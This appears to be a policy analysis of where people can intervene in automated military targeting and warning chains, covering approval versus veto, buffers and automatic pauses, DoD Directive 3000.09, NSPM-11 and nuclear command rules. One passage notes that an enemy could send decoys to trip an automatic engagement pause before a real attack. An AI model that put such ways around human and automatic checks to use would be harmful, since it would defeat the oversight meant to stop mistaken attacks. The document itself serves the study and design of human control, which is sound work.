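| Where people could intervene | Error the check could catch | Time it costs | Who is likely to object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before a merged track goes to other commands | Two aircraft merged into one, a wrong identity or a report counted twice | About 30 seconds per disputed track | Air-defence commanders who want every unit to see a threat at once |
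| Before a conventional alert enters nuclear warning | A fault or conventional attack that looks like the start of a nuclear one | One to three minutes | Planners who fear a surprise attack on leaders or bombers |
| Before forces go to higher readiness | A false warning that would lead to moves an opponent can see | About two minutes | Commanders whose forces are vulnerable on the ground |
| Before weapons release | A friendly or civilian aircraft labelled hostile | Seconds to minutes | Crews under attack |
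| Before a second shot | A mistake that the first shot has revealed | The flight time of the first missile | Crews who fire twice because one missile may miss |

**Before sharing a merged track.** Checking every track would be impractical. If a network produces 600 an hour and each check takes 30 seconds, checking them all would occupy five people full time. If sensors disagree about only 5 per cent of the tracks, one person could check the disputed ones in 15 minutes. The network could also share a disputed track at once, marked "unconfirmed", and prevent any weapon from using it until someone has checked it. The other commands would then lose no warning time. But checking only disputed tracks would miss an error that every sensor shares.

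**Before nuclear warning.** Planners have a serious objection to a three-minute pause here, because it would take up a tenth of a long-range missile's 30-minute flight and a quarter of a submarine-launched missile's 12-minute flight. The officer could use the pause to ask what conventional event would produce the same signs. That requires someone who knows what is happening in the conventional war, and a separate nuclear warning centre might not have such a person on duty.

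**Before raising readiness.** The best place for a pause is between precautions an opponent cannot see, such as calling crews to their aircraft, and those it can see, such as launching them. Any action that follows automatically from another needs the same attention. In June 1980, for example, officers called a conference to end a false alarm, and the conference caused the Pacific Command to launch its aircraft.

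People must be able to stop the chain before weapons release. Most rules on autonomous weapons concentrate on this point, where time is often shortest. Montgomery opens with a fictional attack in which a US destroyer's crew have less than five seconds to respond to supersonic missiles, and the ship is lost because it needs an operator's permission to respond. A radar 16 metres above the sea first detects a missile flying nine metres above the water when it is about 29 kilometres away. At three times the speed of sound, the missile covers that distance in under half a minute.

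One place to let a crew stop the chain is before a second shot. Suppose one interceptor has a 70 per cent chance of hitting. If two are fired together and their chances are independent, there is a 91 per cent chance that at least one hits. If there is time, the crew can fire one, check the result and fire the second only if the first misses. This gives the same 91 per cent and lets them stop after a mistake. If there is no time for a second shot, waiting lowers the chance of a hit from 91 to 70 per cent. The pause is therefore much riskier against a close, fast target than against a slow or distant one.

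A minute spent checking a track before sharing it is usually more useful than a minute spent checking just before firing, because the early check protects every command that would have received the track, while the later one protects against only a single shot. But early checks cannot catch errors that arise later, such as a missile locking on to the wrong aircraft.

### Approval, veto or limits set in advance

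The strictest position requires a person to approve every lethal decision. Besides the moral case for human responsibility, this has the practical advantage that the weapon does not fire if the person is distracted or unsure. It also limits the pace of attacks. If each approval takes 30 seconds, one officer can authorise at most 120 attacks an hour, so a fault cannot use up a ship's missiles in minutes. These benefits disappear if the officer approves every request without checking it.

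When a supervisor has only a veto, the weapon fires unless someone stops it, so an attack goes ahead if the officer is distracted. That is worse than requiring approval when most tracks are friendly, but better when most are enemy missiles, so the choice between the two should depend on what is in the sky. In 2003, Patriot batteries had a setting suited to a heavy missile attack, although the airspace was full of friendly aircraft. Hawley later advised training crews to recognise doubtful cases and leaving the final decision to them.

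Montgomery argues that both arrangements can assume people have time that they no longer have. She also doubts that human judgement is reliably better than a machine's, particularly in confrontations that fall between peace and war, where crews must protect civilians and defend themselves. She thinks AI could help them do both better. Her argument is strong for missiles that arrive within seconds, but it does not extend to a staff choosing buildings to attack next week.

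For the fastest threats, people can use their judgement beforehand by setting limits on an automatic defence. A captain might allow it to fire only for ten minutes, only at objects faster than any airliner, and only within a certain area. These limits work best when they rely on simple measurements, because a rule to fire only at missiles gives no protection when the software has mistaken a jet for a missile.

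Galey calls decisions loosely coupled when units can act without waiting for headquarters. This does not settle which arrangement to use, because a local crew may have the right to decide but no evidence except the network's label.

### Buffers, pauses and separable networks

Engineers can also build slack into the network by adding buffers, which hold data or orders until a person or an independent check releases them. A buffer protects other systems from a sudden error, but it can fill up. If five disputed tracks arrive each minute and an officer clears two, the queue grows by three a minute. After ten minutes, a new track waits 15 minutes for attention. Crews will then bypass the buffer, or the information will be useless by the time the officer releases it.

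An automatic pause stops part of the system when something unusual happens. A limit of ten automatic engagements a minute would let a battery respond to 40 drones in five minutes but would interrupt its defence against 60 in the same time. A higher limit would allow more mistakes before the pause. An enemy who learned the limit could send decoys to trigger the pause just before a real attack. A safer pause might stop only engagements that rest on one source, provided the software counts the sources correctly.

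Separable networks are ones that people can disconnect from one another and keep using. Dakota Digital Academy's *Limits to Automated & AI-Controlled Military Systems*, an opinion article by a participant in Pentagon war games, argues for keeping mature stand-alone tools and training people to navigate, communicate and fight without the network. It says malicious code could corrupt many units' equipment at once, whereas a disloyal soldier can harm only those nearby. Skilled operators might also notice when equipment is failing without a warning on its display.

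The article accepts that some threats demand highly automated systems, and that maintaining human skills and older equipment would cost more. It includes no tests of how well units fight after disconnecting from the network. They might fight badly, because a battery that disconnects to escape a false track also loses the true tracks of friendly aircraft. Systems that appear separate may also share a satellite clock or a software supplier. When systems reconnect, someone must decide which of two conflicting pictures is correct.

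*Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues for much closer integration through one government-owned layer of software that would coordinate drones from every service and supplier. It criticises the services for each building their own version. A common layer could still keep faults from spreading if its users could divide it into sections that keep working, and if crews regularly practised doing so. Exercises could measure how many units still hit the right targets an hour after the layer is divided.

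### What current rules require

The main US rule is *DoD Directive 3000.09*, which the Department of Defense issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. One of its purposes is to reduce failures that could lead to "unintended engagements". According to the department's summary, weapons must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and must perform reliably under realistic conditions. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the revision kept the ambiguity of the 2012 wording.

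An autonomous weapon must normally pass one senior review before formal development and another before it enters service. Breaking Defense reports that the deputy defence secretary can waive either or both for urgent military need. The directive that requires these reviews also exempts some supervised weapons that defend crewed bases and ships against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle.

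On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires AI systems to be controllable, meaning that people can observe a system's actions and their results, and correct the system when necessary. This nearly describes an intervention point, but the definition sets no time limit and does not require independent evidence. Nguyen and Horowitz, of the Council on Foreign Relations, discuss how the memorandum places accountability within the chain of command instead of with outside regulators.

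The memorandum also requires that no company be able to disable or materially change a military AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. Commanders have good reason to want this, because a supplier could otherwise switch off a tool during a battle. But it means that a company that discovers a dangerous fault cannot shut the system down on its own, so the armed forces need their own quick way to withdraw the software.

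The deadline for the revised directive passed in early September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published it. In a June letter, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, asked how the department would limit the risks if the revision shortened testing or reduced human judgement. His office listed six questions, including how the revised directive would prevent AI-enabled systems from firing on US troops.

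Congress may set firmer requirements. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft defence bill that would require human supervision, a way to intervene or terminate, manual fail-safes, and records of how a system selected its targets. The bill would also create a repository of failures and near misses, which researchers need to measure how often people catch errors. None of the listed requirements sets a minimum time for intervention. The office that would test the systems faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

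These provisions are not law. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) shows that by mid-October the full House had passed its version of the bill, while the Senate version was still the committee's text.

### Nuclear decisions and international rules

Governments have agreed on little about human control of nuclear weapons beyond the basic principle. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use these weapons, but their statement was not a treaty and provided no means of checking compliance. A month later Congress declared in the annual defence act that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's nuclear decisions. The provision is a statement of policy and sets no detailed test.

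The Biden administration's guidance went further and prohibited removing people from actions critical to informing the president's decision, as well as executing it. NSPM-11 rescinded the memorandum behind that guidance, along with "associated guidance", which appears to include the prohibition. The 2026 Senate draft would ban AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but the Arms Control Association notes that it would not ban AI from nuclear targeting. A president could therefore make the final choice alone and still depend on software for the warning, the targets and the options.

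Even if governments wanted a treaty, verifying it would be difficult. Fujimoto and Benz give the example of two Soviet missiles that looked identical, although an arms treaty banned only one of them. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons from their warheads. No comparable instrument can show whether an officer has a real chance to overrule a program. Governments could instead share information about how they test military AI or invite each other to observe exercises, which would build some confidence but would not prove compliance.

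The United Nations has moved slowly. In December 2024 the General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for further consultations on autonomous weapons. A year later it adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command and communications, without the support of the United States or Russia. Neither resolution is binding. A separate group of government experts has been drafting possible rules on autonomous weapons, and 42 states said in September 2025 that the group's draft was ready for negotiations.

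Allies have not agreed on one standard either. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development site, compares the American wording with Britain's "context-appropriate human involvement" and NATO's "appropriate levels of judgment and care". An operation linking all three partners could satisfy each wording even if none of them knew who was supposed to stop a mistaken attack.

### Do rules for weapons cover a chain?

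Directive 3000.09 treats a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further operator input. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, draws the line at target selection, so a weapon is semi-autonomous if a person selects the target.

A chain of linked systems can blur the line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons. Suppose one program merges sensor reports, another ranks the results, and a third assigns a missile to each target. An officer then has ten seconds to approve the list. The missile counts as semi-autonomous because a person selected its target, and none of the programs is a weapon in the ordinary sense. Each part may comply with the rules even though the officer has added almost nothing to the decision.

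CSIS argues that the directive's definition already describes what software does, but officials still apply it mainly to drones and munitions. CSIS proposes extending the definition to any software agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the directive does not cover the use of AI or specific procedures for testing it.

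The proposed definition would close part of the gap, but the officer's ten-second approval would still count as intervention, so the definition would not cover the chain. CSIS also suggests covering any agent whose actions can lead to death or destruction. That would cover the whole chain, but it might also cover a program that schedules fuel deliveries, and reviewers would have far too much to examine.

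A more workable rule would apply to connections that shorten the path from a report to a weapon or a nuclear alert. Before approving such a link, reviewers would identify who can stop an error, measure how long that person takes, and test whether the stop order works when the network is damaged. They would repeat the test whenever a new link or software update changed the path. Commanders would object that networks change weekly and that repeated reviews would delay improvements. To limit those delays, routine updates could go ahead after automated tests, with a full exercise only when an update removes a human step or a separate source of evidence, or makes the path significantly faster.
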